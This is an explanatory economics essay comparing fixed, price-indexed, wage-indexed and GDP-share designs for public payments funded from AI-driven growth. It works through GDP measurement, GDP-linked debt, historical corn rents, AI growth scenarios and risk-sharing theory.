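# Fixed Amounts or Shares of National Output: Designing Public Claims on AI-Generated Wealth

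## Fixed claims, share claims and how national output is counted

A public claim on AI-generated wealth is a government's promise to pay its residents part of what the economy gains from artificial intelligence (AI). The government can promise a fixed sum of money or a share of some total, most often national output. Suppose a country produces $90,000 of goods and services per person each year, and its government offers a one-adult household a choice between $9,000 a year and 10% of output per person. Both options pay $9,000 in the first year. If output per person later doubles, the fixed sum is still $9,000, while the share pays $18,000. If output per person instead falls by a tenth in a recession, the share pays $8,100 and the fixed sum stays at $9,000.

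The $9,000 is a fixed claim and the 10% is a share claim. A price-indexed claim, which sits between them, starts at $9,000 and rises each year with a consumer price index, so it always buys about the same goods. Without indexing, inflation of 5% a year halves the value of a fixed sum in 14 years, as the economist Debraj Ray (2016) pointed out in *The Universal Basic Share*. Even with indexing, Ray argued, a basic income remains "a fixed commitment" that lets a small group of owners divide any further rise in profits. He proposed instead a universal basic share, a fixed fraction of gross domestic product (GDP, the standard measure of a country's output) paid equally to everyone. He also argued that a country that wants a share should begin with one, because once a government has settled on a fixed amount, nobody wants to exchange it for a share that looks risky.

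### Why AI makes the choice matter

In an economy that grows by a steady 2% a year, a parliament can set a public claim as a fixed amount, review it every few years and never be far from the right level. AI makes this harder because informed people disagree about how fast output will grow and who will receive the gains.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners ran between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 401 members of the public, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong track records. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The survey also asked about a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI surpasses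 people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports, economists forecast growth of 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth's share of wealth to rise from 71.2% to 80%.

These numbers are moderate compared with those in the public debate, where, Morningstar complains, predictions of 30% annual growth compete with warnings of mass unemployment. Output doubles in 28 years at 2.5% growth, in 20 years at 3.5% and in under three years at 30%. A government that promises a fixed sum has to guess the growth rate, while one that promises a share of output does not, although it still has to find the money.

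The division of national output is uncertain as well as its growth. Most households receive their part of output as pay, and the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) measures how large that part is. In the United States it fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after staying between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). AI cannot explain the whole fall, because most of it came before the current generation of AI systems existed. The series that Phillips (2026) charted in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, and it has stayed mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010.

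Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said at Yale in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers. He said that if AI companies keep competing, AI may become a cheap commodity whose gains spread widely, but if a few companies win, the gains may go to their owners. Reuters quoted him as saying, "No one knows the degree to which the benefits will be shared." In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) had said that lower- and middle-income workers might benefit most.

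The choice between a fixed claim and a share claim matters more when the labour share falls, because households ordinarily benefit from growth through their pay. Suppose output per person doubles from $90,000 to $180,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 30%. Total pay stays at $54,000 per person. A worker on average pay gains nothing from the doubling if they hold a fixed claim, but gains $9,000 a year if they hold a claim to 10% of output per person.

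Politicians in at least two countries proposed public claims on AI in 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described a US Senate bill for a fund that would pay dividends, and the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*. The dividend in the US bill is a share, 5% of a fund whose value would move with the AI companies it owned. It can easily be mistaken for a fixed sum because *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) gave it as $1,000 a person in the headline figures.

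### What GDP counts

GDP is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Including only final goods and services prevents double counting. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2 and the baker sells the bread for $4, GDP rises by $4, although $7 has changed hands.

Statisticians can calculate the $4 in three ways, which the English Court of Appeal describes in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), a dispute over securities linked to Argentina's GDP. They can add up what buyers spend on final products ($4), the value that each producer adds ($1, $1 and $2), or the wages, interest, rent and profits that the three businesses pay out (also $4). In practice, statistical offices mix the methods. They also decide what to count. State schooling counts although no customer buys it, a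 parent's unpaid childcare does not, and countries treat the black economy differently. The rule for what counts is called the production boundary.

The other measures are easiest to see in a country that produces only bread. In the first year it bakes 100 loaves and sells them at $4 each, so its GDP is $400. In the second year it bakes 110 loaves and sells them at $5.

| Measure | Meaning | The second year in the bread economy |
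|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | Final output at the same year's prices | 110 × $5 = $550, up 37.5% |
| Real GDP | Output at the prices of a chosen base year, so that only quantities move it | 110 × $4 = $440, up 10% |
| Deflator | The price index that turns nominal into real GDP | $550 ÷ $440 = 1.25, so prices rose by 25% |
| Labour share | The part of national income paid for work | Bakers earn $330 of the $550, or 60% |
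| Gross national income (GNI) | GDP plus income residents receive from abroad, minus income paid to foreigners | Residents receive $20 from abroad and foreign owners take $50 in profit: $550 + $20 − $50 = $520 |

A law that promises "10% of output" could therefore mean $55, $44 or $52 in the second year, depending on whether it names nominal GDP, real GDP or GNI. Ray stressed that nominal GDP is practical for cash payments because it already includes inflation, so the claim needs no separate price index. Real GDP is the right measure of whether a country has produced more, so some government securities pay according to real growth. The choice between GDP and GNI matters most where foreigners own much of the capital. If a foreign company runs data centres in a country and takes the profits home, those profits count toward the host's GDP but not its GNI.

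Nominal and real GDP growth can diverge sharply. In the second quarter of 2026, American nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% and real GDP at 1.5%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026). The gap implies that the GDP deflator rose at about 6.4%. The bureau's price index for consumer spending rose at 5.3%, about a point less. A share of nominal GDP would therefore have grown considerably faster that quarter than a claim that followed consumer prices, even though real growth was slow.

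GDP figures are also revised after publication. By late October, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) showed real growth of 2.2% for the same second quarter. Larger changes come with rebasing, when statisticians replace the reference year for real GDP and often its sources and methods. International guidance recommends doing this every five to ten years, so a lifetime claim would go through many rebasings. The Court of Appeal said that "'true' GDP does not exist as a real world concept". In its account, every published figure is an estimate that depends on choices about scope, prices and base year, and a government controls many of those choices. A government that owed its citizens a share of GDP would therefore influence how its own debt was measured.

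### The four parts of a claim

Any claim of this kind has a payment rule, a base, a way of measuring the base, and terms that keep the promise in force. The payment rule is the formula, such as $9,000, $9,000 raised with prices, or 10%. The base is the total that a share claim takes a percentage of. Proposals for a universal basic share have used three bases. Ray first proposed a share of government spending and later a share of GDP, while the University of Oslo's research magazine Apollon quotes Ray and the economist Kalle Moene proposing a share of GNI.

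Measurement covers which statistic applies, who publishes it, and when. Ray suggested dividing the previous year's GDP by an estimate of the population. That is sensible at ordinary growth rates, where using year-old GDP reduces a household's payment by 2% or 3%. At 30% growth, it would reduce the payment by nearly a quarter.

The terms include any floor or cap (the least and the most that the claim can pay), the procedure for changing the formula, and what happens when the statistic changes. A fixed claim needs only a payment rule and terms, which is an advantage. A price-indexed claim also depends on one price index, and Ray warned that even here governments might manipulate the indexing formula once a very large payment depended on it. A share claim depends on all four parts.

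### What state-contingent debt can teach

The closest experience comes from government borrowing through state-contingent debt, whose payments depend on a measured event or quantity. The International Monetary Fund's *State-Contingent Debt Instruments for sovereigns* lists GDP, commodity prices and natural disasters as possible triggers. The aim is for payments to fall automatically when a country is least able to make them. These contracts include GDP-linked bonds, whose interest or principal moves with GDP, and GDP warrants, which pay only if GDP or its growth passes a threshold. They are useful here because governments had to specify exactly which GDP figure counts and how a rebasing affects the payment, and people with money at stake then tested the wording. Argentina lost such a dispute over its warrants, and 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024)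 records that the Court of Appeal left a €1.33 billion award in place in June 2024.

There are few examples of such debt, and they come disproportionately from countries in financial trouble. The IMF (2017) found that governments had used it only sporadically in normal times but commonly when restructuring debts. Most of the debt managers it surveyed had no immediate plans to issue any. The IMF stressed that confidence in the integrity and timeliness of the data matters and that complicated designs cause trouble. These lessons still apply closely to a public claim, because a badly drafted formula goes wrong in the same way whether a hedge fund or a pensioner holds the claim.

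The comparison is much weaker on what keeps a promise in force. Argentina's warrants were contracts, which investors could enforce in a London court. Four institutional and corporate investors brought the case, and the judge ordered payment of the coupon due to all holders. By the estimates before the court, small private investors held between 35% and 43.5% of the securities, so many ordinary people stood to gain from a lawsuit they could hardly have run themselves. Citizens can often sue for a statutory payment that the law currently grants them, but in most countries they cannot stop the legislature from changing the law. A government may not even need to change the law to reduce the payment's value. In Ray's example, a sum loses half its value in 14 years if the government does nothing.

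Bondholders can also sell their claims. Argentina's warrants became tradable after 180 days and were listed on the Buenos Aires and Luxembourg exchanges, so holders who distrusted the official statistics could sell, and everyone else would see the price fall. Citizens generally cannot sell an entitlement, which protects households that might otherwise sign away a lifetime of payments for very little when short of cash. But it also means there is no market price that would fall if citizens lost trust in the statistics.

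Investors also have influence at the drafting stage. Lawyers for several institutions reviewed Argentina's terms before it issued the securities, and the IMF expects buyers of unfamiliar instruments to demand a higher return. A government that later wants to end the contract has to negotiate with the holders. In December 2025, Ukraine gave holders about $3.5 billion of new notes to retire $2.6 billion of warrants, according to its Ministry of Finance's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants*. A legislature that trims a benefit formula doesn't have to offer recipients anything in return.

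Unlike foreign bondholders, citizens can vote. Ray expected a universal share to give the majority a direct interest in better tax collection, because everyone's payment would depend on public money. Voters with that interest might also defend the payment itself, but they would need to notice a change in a deflator or base year as readily as a cut in the amount on a cheque.

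## What each payment rule delivers when growth speeds up

A legislature can write any of the common payment rules in one line. In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the promise started, and the first payment is $9,000. P(t) is the consumer price index, W(t) is the average wage, and Y(t) is nominal GDP per person, which is $90,000 in year 0. The growth of real GDP per person over the previous year is g(t).

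| Rule | Payment in year t |
|---|---|
| Fixed money sum | $9,000 |
| Price-indexed sum | $9,000 × P(t) ÷ P(0) |
| Wage-indexed sum | $9,000 × W(t) ÷ W(0) |
| Share of nominal GDP per person | 10% × Y(t) |
| Growth-triggered payment | 10% × Y(t) if g(t) is above 3%, otherwise nothing |

The 3% threshold is arbitrary, and the growth triggers in actual government securities are more elaborate. Under the wage rule, payments follow the average wage, which equals the labour share times output per person, divided by the fraction of people who have jobs. If the labour share and that fraction stay the same, wages keep pace with output per person, and the wage-indexed sum pays exactly what the share of output pays. If only the labour share falls, the wage-indexed sum pays less.

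### Twenty years at 2% and at 15%

If prices rise 2% a year for twenty years, they end up 1.02^20 = 1.486 times as high, and the fixed $9,000 buys what $6,060 buys today. The price-indexed sum still buys what $9,000 buys today. The share pays a tenth of output per person, so its value depends on real growth. If real output per person grows 2% a year, it reaches about $133,700 in today's money, and the share pays $13,400. At 15% a year, output per person grows 16.4-fold to about $1.47 million, and the share pays $147,000.

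| Payment in year 20, in today's money (and as a percentage of output per person) | 2% real growth | 15% real growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed money sum | $6,060 (4.5%) | $6,060 (0.4%) |
| Price-indexed sum | $9,000 (6.7%) | $9,000 (0.6%) |
| Wage-indexed sum, labour share steady at 60% | $13,400 (10%) | $147,000 (10%) |
| Wage-indexed sum, labour share down to 45% | $10,000 (7.5%) | $110,000 (7.5%) |
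| Share of nominal GDP per person | $13,400 (10%) | $147,000 (10%) |
| Growth-triggered payment | nothing | $147,000 (10%) |

No large rich country has come near twenty years of 15% growth. American real GDP per person was 1.8% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Real gross domestic product per capita*. In the previous four quarters, year-over-year growth stayed between 1.6% and 2.3%. The median respondent in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected 2.5% growth. At that rate, the share would pay about $14,700 after twenty years, only $1,400 more than at 2%. By then, the share would pay a few thousand dollars a year more than a price-indexed sum if the median forecast is right, and well over $100,000 more if the boldest predictions are.

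### The college rents of 1576

An English law of 1576 put a fixed claim and an indexed claim into the same lease, which let people compare them two centuries later. Adam Smith described the law in *The Wealth of Nations*, in a chapter that AdamSmithWorks' *Book I, Chapter V* reprints with an editor's notes. It required the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, along with Winchester and Eton, to take at least a third of their farmland rent in grain or its current market price. The law fixed the amount of grain by converting that third at 6s. 8d. per quarter of wheat, the unit in which merchants sold grain. A lease that had brought in £60 a year would bring in £40 in money and 60 quarters of wheat, worth £20 at the set rate.

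By 1765, when the jurist William Blackstone described these leases, the corn part commonly brought in nearly double the money part. On the £60 lease, the wheat would bring in almost £80, while the money part was still £40. Wheat cost about four times as much as in 1576, so the £40 bought only as much wheat as £10 had then. That price rise averaged only about 0.7% a year. At 2% inflation, a fixed sum loses three quarters of its value in 70 years.

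English coins contained almost the same weight of silver throughout, and Smith attributed the whole loss to silver losing value. In Scotland and France, where rulers had also reduced the silver in the coins, some old rents had shrunk to almost nothing. The colleges gained from the corn they received, and the historian Thomas Fuller wrote in 1655 that "though their rents stand still, their revenues do increase."

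A corn rent was a price-indexed claim whose index contained a single good. The college received the same 60 quarters however much the farm produced, so the rent protected it from rising prices but gave it no share of any improvement in farming. Smith noted that corn could double in price from one year to the next, from 25 to 50 shillings a quarter in his example, which made a corn rent less steady than a money rent over short periods. A modern consumer price index largely avoids this problem by averaging over many goods, but it keeps the second weakness Smith saw. Labourers earn more corn in a country that is growing richer, so a fixed quantity of corn buys less and less of their work. The price-indexed sum in the table falls in the same way relative to output per person, from 10% to 0.6%.

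### A year in which output falls by a fifth

If output per person falls by a fifth in year 21, after twenty years of 2% growth, the share drops from $13,400 to $10,700 in today's money. The price-indexed sum stays at $9,000, but its cost rises from 6.7% to 8.4% of output. The fixed sum loses only another year's inflation, leaving it worth about $5,940. The wage-indexed sum probably falls much less than the share, because employers in a recession usually cut jobs before they cut pay. If they freeze pay for the year, the sum loses 2% of its buying power.

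The value of the share depends heavily on timing. At 2% growth, it takes just over eleven years to make up for a fall of a fifth, so such a slump in the first decade would push the share below the price-indexed sum. At 15% growth, two years are enough to recover.

Falls of this size are rare, but the United States has had one. FRED's *Gross domestic product per capita* gives nominal GDP per person as $623 in 1931 and $476 in 1932, a drop of 24%. It fell 47% from 1929 to 1933, so a 10% share would have gone from $86 to $46. Prices fell too, which would have softened the share's loss in purchasing power and made a fixed sum worth more.

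The recovery from that slump shows that a growth trigger can pay out while people are still far poorer than they were before. Nominal GDP per person rose by 16% in 1934 but was still 38% below its 1929 level. A trigger that compared each year's nominal figure with the previous year's would have paid out in 1934, but would have paid nothing in 1929 if growth that year had been ordinary. A trigger tied to a long-run path of output avoids this, but someone has to choose the path.

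A trigger also needs to specify which growth rate it uses. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% that quarter. The 1.8% figure above covers the same quarter, but it measures growth in output per person over a full year, while the 4.3% is one quarter's growth in total output scaled up to a year. With a 3% threshold, only the 4.3% rate would trigger a payment.

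### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) offers more careful growth paths than a flat 15%. The researchers work at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their model covers the United States up to 2030 and divides work into tasks that either people or capital can perform. In the model, AI can take over or assist with tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers, but it has no direct effect on other jobs, such as construction. Without AI, GDP would grow at 2% a year and labour would receive 60% of income.

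The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects by 2030, how much it raises productivity on them, how often it replaces the worker, and how many new tasks appear for people. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, more than doubles productivity on them, and replaces the worker 90% of the time, while no new tasks appear. In the modest scenario, it affects 4% of tasks and replaces the worker half the time, and one new task appears for every two that AI automates.

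| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Price-indexed sum, against the same year without AI | no change | no change | no change |
| Wage-indexed sum, against the same year without AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Share of GDP per person, against the same year without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Payment triggered by growth above 3% | nothing | pays | pays |

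The payment rows are calculated from the model's figures for prices, wages and output. Growth reaches a rate of 15.4% by 2030, but output by then is only a third above its no-AI path, so the rules have not yet had time to diverge as they do over twenty years.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their model leaves out robotics, which is largely why it stops in 2030, as well as financial crises and any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs. They think the model probably understates how much AI will speed up research. When they ran survey answers from American adults through the model, the median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario.

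The wage results depend heavily on how easily investors can add capital such as data centres. If capital is harder to add than the main version assumes, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above its no-AI path but the average wage is 9% below it. A wage-indexed sum would then pay less than it would have without AI, while a share of GDP would pay a fifth more. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a parliament that chose a rule in 2026 could not have known which scenario it was in.

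### How far the labour share can fall

In the extreme scenario, total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because labour receives 45% of output instead of 60%, but output is 32% higher (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). The economist Alex Tabarrok had already worked out how far the labour share can fall before workers as a group lose income in the Marginal Revolution post *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*

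The baseline is 2% annual growth with a 60% labour share. If output grows at rate g with AI, the break-even labour share after T years, at which total labour income equals its baseline level, is 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))^T. After ten years of 5% growth, it is 60% × 1.219 ÷ 1.629, or about 45%.

| Growth with AI, for ten years | Output against the no-AI path | Break-even labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +10% | 54% |
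| 5% | +34% | 45% |
| 10% | +113% | 28% |
| 15% | +232% | 18% |

The 60% starting point is conventional, but the latest American figure is 52.8%, which puts the break-even labour share after ten years of 5% growth at about 39.5%. From either starting point, labour can lose about a quarter of its share over the decade before total pay falls below its no-AI path. If the share fell from 60% to 45% in only three years of 5% growth, total pay would be 18% below that path, because output would not have grown enough to offset the smaller share.

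Tabarrok applied this to three stylised views of AI, each over ten years, and calculated the transfer that would return labour as a whole to its no-AI income. The two right-hand columns below add what the $9,000 claims from the earlier example would be worth after ten years.

| View | Growth | Labour share | Transfer needed (% of GDP) | Price-indexed $9,000 (% of GDP) | Share claim (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
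| Pessimist about AI's productivity | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% | 10% |
| Economic optimist | 4.1% | 51.4% | none | 6.7% | 10% |
| Technological optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 10% |

Tabarrok was struck by the 5.3% figure, which he considered manageable for an economy in which labour gets less than a quarter of output. The price-indexed sum would cover less than three quarters of the gap, even if owners of capital paid for the whole claim and every dollar went to workers. In the pessimist's slow-growing economy, the same $9,000 covers the gap three times over. A price-indexed sum therefore more than covers workers' losses when they are small, but falls short in the one case where labour's share collapses.

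Tabarrok's arithmetic assumes that growth will be fast whenever the labour share falls a long way, which may not happen. He later reran the Anthropic scenarios over ten years and reports in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) that only the modest one leaves labour as a whole short. But Korinek and colleagues also describe a case in which AI replaces many workers while making their tasks only moderately cheaper, and capital is slow to expand. In that case, output in 2030 is 7.2% above its no-AI path, but total pay is lower by 4.3% of no-AI GDP. Fully compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gains.

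### What the average hides

Total pay is nearly unchanged in the extreme scenario, but almost every worker's pay changes. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% below their no-AI path, and cognitive employment is 21.5% lower than in mid-2026. Together these cut the group's total pay by 31%. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher because workers there have become scarce, and their gain in total pay nearly offsets the cognitive workers' loss. The model understates how much these changes vary among workers, because it gives everyone in a group the same wage.

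In this scenario, the average wage rises by 9.7% but total pay rises by only 0.5%, because unemployment reaches 11.9% and the average wage leaves out people who have no wage. A payment indexed to the average wage would therefore rise partly because nurses' aides and electricians were earning more, and it would not reflect the accountants who were out of work.

Suppose that without AI, an office worker would earn $80,000 in 2030 and a share claim would pay $10,000. In the extreme scenario, the worker earns $9,200 less and the claim pays $3,240 more, which makes up about a third of the loss. A colleague who is out of work all year loses $80,000 and gets the same $3,240 increase. An electrician who would also have earned $80,000 earns nearly $27,000 more and gets the $3,240 as well.

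Korinek and colleagues estimate that restoring cognitive workers' total pay would take about 9% of GDP a year, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They say no government has made transfers on that scale in response to technological change. Tabarrok finds this too gloomy, because over ten years many accountants will retire and young people will train as nurses instead, so the occupations can shrink without each worker having to move. He also points out that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid slave owners about 5% of GDP after abolition. His point about retirement is good, although he concedes it helps little by 2030. The precedents are weaker, because one was a brief emergency, the other was a single settlement, and both were well short of 9%.

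None of the five formulas accounts for what the recipient has lost. Whichever one a government chooses for the universal claim, it needs a separate program, such as unemployment insurance, to compensate the office worker more than the electrician.

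## Who should carry the risk that growth is fast or slow

Whatever formula a government chooses, somebody gains or loses when growth differs from the forecast. Under a price-indexed claim, taxpayers and owners of capital carry all of this risk, because they keep everything that fast growth adds and owe the same amount after a slump. Under a share claim, recipients carry part of the risk. The economic theory of risk sharing is well developed, but its recommendation here depends heavily on what happens to wages when AI speeds up growth.

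### The universal basic share

In 2016, Ray listed six merits of a universal basic share. Rich and poor countries can both adopt one because it scales with national income, and a government can start with a small share. The cost falls when GDP falls, which protects the budget. The payment needs no price index. Voters gain a reason to demand better tax collection. Everyone also shares in the country's growing prosperity, which Ray thought mattered most in the long run.

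That last advantage answers Ray's complaint that even an indexed basic income leaves the growing surplus to a few owners. Ray feared that politics would then be reduced to annual debates about adjusting the payment.

The formula suits any country, but some would find it harder to raise the money. Ray and Kalle Moene told Apollon that they had in mind 10% to 12% of national income, which would pay each Indian about the poverty line and each Norwegian about 90,000 kroner. Ray estimated in his post that paying every Indian 10,000 rupees a year, then about $150, would cost 9% of GDP, or a quarter of all government spending and subsidies. The *D. T. Lakdawala Memorial Lecture 2019* objects that India collects only about 11% of GDP in taxes, and proposes paying each person about 1% of per capita GDP instead. On Ray's figures, that would have been about $17 a year. Starting that low makes the claim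 more affordable, but Ray expected Indian growth to double the payment every 10 to 12 years, so it would take more than thirty years to reach $150.

Ray is right that inflation cannot erode a share of nominal GDP in the way it erodes a fixed sum, but linking a fixed sum to a price index protects its purchasing power more closely. If imported fuel becomes more expensive, consumer prices rise at once, but GDP may not rise with them because it includes only what the country produces. India already adjusts the pay and pensions of public employees for the cost of living, so indexing is feasible there. Ray's worry that officials would tamper with the index applies equally to GDP.

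Ray's tax argument has a gap, because a share of GDP pays the same amount whether or not the government collects its taxes, at least until the government runs out of money. A share of government spending, which was Ray's original idea, would give recipients a more direct interest in tax collection, because each extra rupee collected and spent would raise their payment. But his colleagues pointed out that a government might then hold spending down, because part of any increase would go to recipients.

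Moene also expected people to register informal work, because that raises recorded national income and so the payment, but an individual has almost no reason to do so. In a country of 1.25 billion people, a worker who adds 100,000 rupees to recorded GDP raises their own payment by far less than a hundredth of a rupee. The effect has to come through voting and organised pressure.

In the university lecture *Sovereign Funds*, Ray (2024) broadens the tax argument into one about "political alignment", which includes less conflict between capital and labour, and then proposes a public fund built from newly issued company shares. People who own part of the whole economy should have less reason to support policies, such as import barriers, that protect their own wages but make the country poorer. With a 10% share, the effect is weak. If an import barrier raises a worker's pay by $1,000 and costs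 the country $2,000 per person, the worker loses $200 through the share and still comes out $800 ahead.

The two remaining merits, a steadier budget and a share in rising prosperity, are both about risk. A payment that falls with GDP protects the government by passing some of the loss to recipients.

### Why recipients might prefer a guarantee

A share claim pays less in a recession, when rent, food and medicine cost about as much as before and many recipients lose their jobs. People also make commitments a year or more ahead. A tenant who signs a lease, or a parent who cuts their hours to retrain, needs to know what next year's payment will be.

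A fixed guarantee has a further advantage because extra money matters less to people as they grow richer. Economists call the rate at which its value falls relative risk aversion. With a relative risk aversion of 1, doubling a person's spending halves the value to them of one more dollar. With a relative risk aversion of 4, it cuts that value to a sixteenth, so the person gains little from a very large payment in a boom and loses a lot from a small cut in a slump.

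Governments can also get through a bad year more easily than poor households, because they can borrow and many poor households cannot do so at a reasonable rate. This is a strong reason for the state to carry the risk of a short recession. Borrowing works less well if growth stays low for decades, because the government then has to repay the debt from a smaller economy than it planned for.

### How two parties should split a risk

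Princeton University's lecture notes *Markets and Efficient Risk-Bearing* (2009) illustrate the theory with two farmers. Farmer A harvests either 30 or 10 units of corn, and farmer B harvests either 40 or 0. Each outcome is equally likely, and the two harvests are independent. Both farmers average 20 units, but A is four times as averse to risk as B. Their pooled harvest is 70, 50, 30 or 10 units. The efficient split gives A one fifth of any deviation from the pooled average of 40, and B the other four fifths. If they divide the benefit of pooling equally, A receives 20, 16, 12 or 8 units for those four totals, which equals a fixed 6 units plus 20% of the pooled harvest.

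The notes also cover the extreme case in which one farmer does not mind risk at all. That farmer should carry all of it, and the other should receive a constant amount. This is the formal argument for a fixed guarantee, with the state or the owners of capital as the farmer who does not mind risk. But Bolton and Harris (2013) point out in *The Dynamics of Optimal Risk Sharing* that someone who keeps insuring another party completely will eventually go bankrupt and can then offer no insurance. The insured party therefore does better to accept some risk, unless the insurer is relatively wealthy. A public guarantee runs the same danger if it is large compared with the tax base.

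The actuary Karl Borch published the general rule in 1962, and Niakh (2023), in *A fixed point approach for computing actuarially fair Pareto optimal risk-sharing rules*, restates it for people who pool their losses. If c is what claimants consume and p is what payers consume, the efficient split satisfies

w × u′(c) = v′(p)

for every possible level of output. Here u′(c) is the value to claimants of one more unit, v′(p) is its value to payers, and w is a constant weight that settles how well the claimants do overall. When the equation holds everywhere, no change can help one side without hurting the other.

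Suppose output is 100 units, of which claimants with a risk aversion of 4 consume 10 and payers with a risk aversion of 1 consume 90. Next year output will be either 1,000 or 50, with equal probability. If claimants hold a fixed 10, payers will have 990 in the boom and 40 in the slump. A unit is worth much more to payers in the slump, so they would give up almost 25 units in the boom to keep one more in the slump. Claimants have 10 either way, so they would trade one unit in the slump for two in the boom. Both sides would therefore gain if the claim paid more than the fixed sum in the boom and less in the slump.

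Claimants and payers also both gain from moving away from a pure 10% share, which would leave claimants with 100 in the boom and 5 in the slump. Payers would then provide one more unit in the slump in exchange for a little over 20 in the boom, and claimants would give up far more than that to get it.

With these risk aversions, an extra unit is worth 1/c⁴ to claimants and 1/p to payers. If w is set so that claimants should get 10 and payers 90 when output is 100, then c = 10 × (p ÷ 90)^¼. The efficient payment is about 18 if output rises to 1,000 and about 8.3 if it falls to 50. The table repeats the calculation for claimants with other levels of risk aversion, keeping that of payers at 1.

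| Claimants' risk aversion | Payment if output is 50 | Payment if output is 100 | Payment if output is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a constant 10% share) | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 10 | 32.8 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 10 | 18.2 |
| 7 | 8.9 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Unlimited (a fixed sum) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the top row, everyone has the same relative risk aversion and constant shares are efficient, a result Niakh also derives. In the other rows, claimants carry less than a proportionate share of the risk. Niakh shows that each side's share of an extra unit of output depends on its risk tolerance, which here is its consumption divided by its risk aversion. At an output of 100, risk tolerance is 2.5 for claimants with a risk aversion of 4 and 90 for payers, so the claimants get 2.7% of the next unit although they hold 10% of the total.

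The right row is uncertain because people differ widely in risk aversion. Bolton and Harris cite an experiment in which the median was about 7, while 5% of people behaved as if theirs were 33 or higher and another 5% as if it were 1.3 or lower. A study of household investment portfolios found a median of 1.62. A single national formula cannot suit everyone. For most plausible values, though, the efficient contract lies between a fixed sum and a share, and is closer to the fixed sum than Ray's proposal is. The theory does not determine how large w should be, so it leaves open how much claimants deserve.

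### Land, status and political influence

The calculation so far assumes that people care only about their own consumption, and that growth supplies more of everything. But nobody can produce more land in the centre of a city. Suppose everyone spends 30% of their money on land, other prices stay the same, and output rises tenfold. People then spend ten times as much on the same land, so its price rises tenfold and the cost of living doubles. The claimants' 18 units now buy only what 9 units bought before, which leaves them worse off than before the boom.

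With the same risk aversions, the efficient payment in this boom rises from 18 to about 30. A price-indexed sum would double to 20 if the index counted land properly, and a 10% share would pay 100. Scarce land therefore moves the efficient contract towards a share, but the payment stays far below what the 10% share would pay. Even with 30 units, claimants would occupy 3% of the land, down from 10% before the boom.

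Status and political influence depend more completely on relative income, because one person's gain is another's loss. With a payment of 18 out of 1,000, the payers' income rises from 9 times the claimants' to 54 times. The payers could then spend much more on lobbying and campaign advertising to cut the claim. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) lists relative consumption and the political power of the rich among the reasons for redistributing more as incomes diverge. It also gives the opposing view, that government owes people a minimum and need not keep their incomes in line with the average. Anyone who holds that view should prefer something near the fixed sum. For those who think a democracy needs its citizens' incomes to stay fairly close together, Ray's argument for a share is much stronger than the consumption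 figures suggest.

### If wages fall while output soars

The 10 units in the example include everything claimants live on, and most people live mainly on wages. Suppose claimants earn 8 units in wages and receive 2 from the public claim. The efficient payment is then the efficient total minus their wages.

| | Output | Wages | Efficient total | Efficient public payment | What a 2% share would pay |
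|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 8 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Slump, wages down a quarter | 50 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Boom, wages unchanged | 1,000 | 8 | 18.2 | 10.2 | 20 |
| Boom, wages halved | 1,000 | 4 | 18.2 | 14.2 | 20 |
| Boom, wages up tenfold | 1,000 | 80 | 18.2 | nothing | 20 |

If AI raises output tenfold and halves wages, the efficient public payment grows sevenfold, even though these claimants are very averse to risk. If wages rise with output, the claimants need no payment. In the slump, the payment should rise slightly, but a share of output would pay half as much as before. Such a share therefore insures workers well against an AI boom that cuts their wages, but badly against an ordinary recession.

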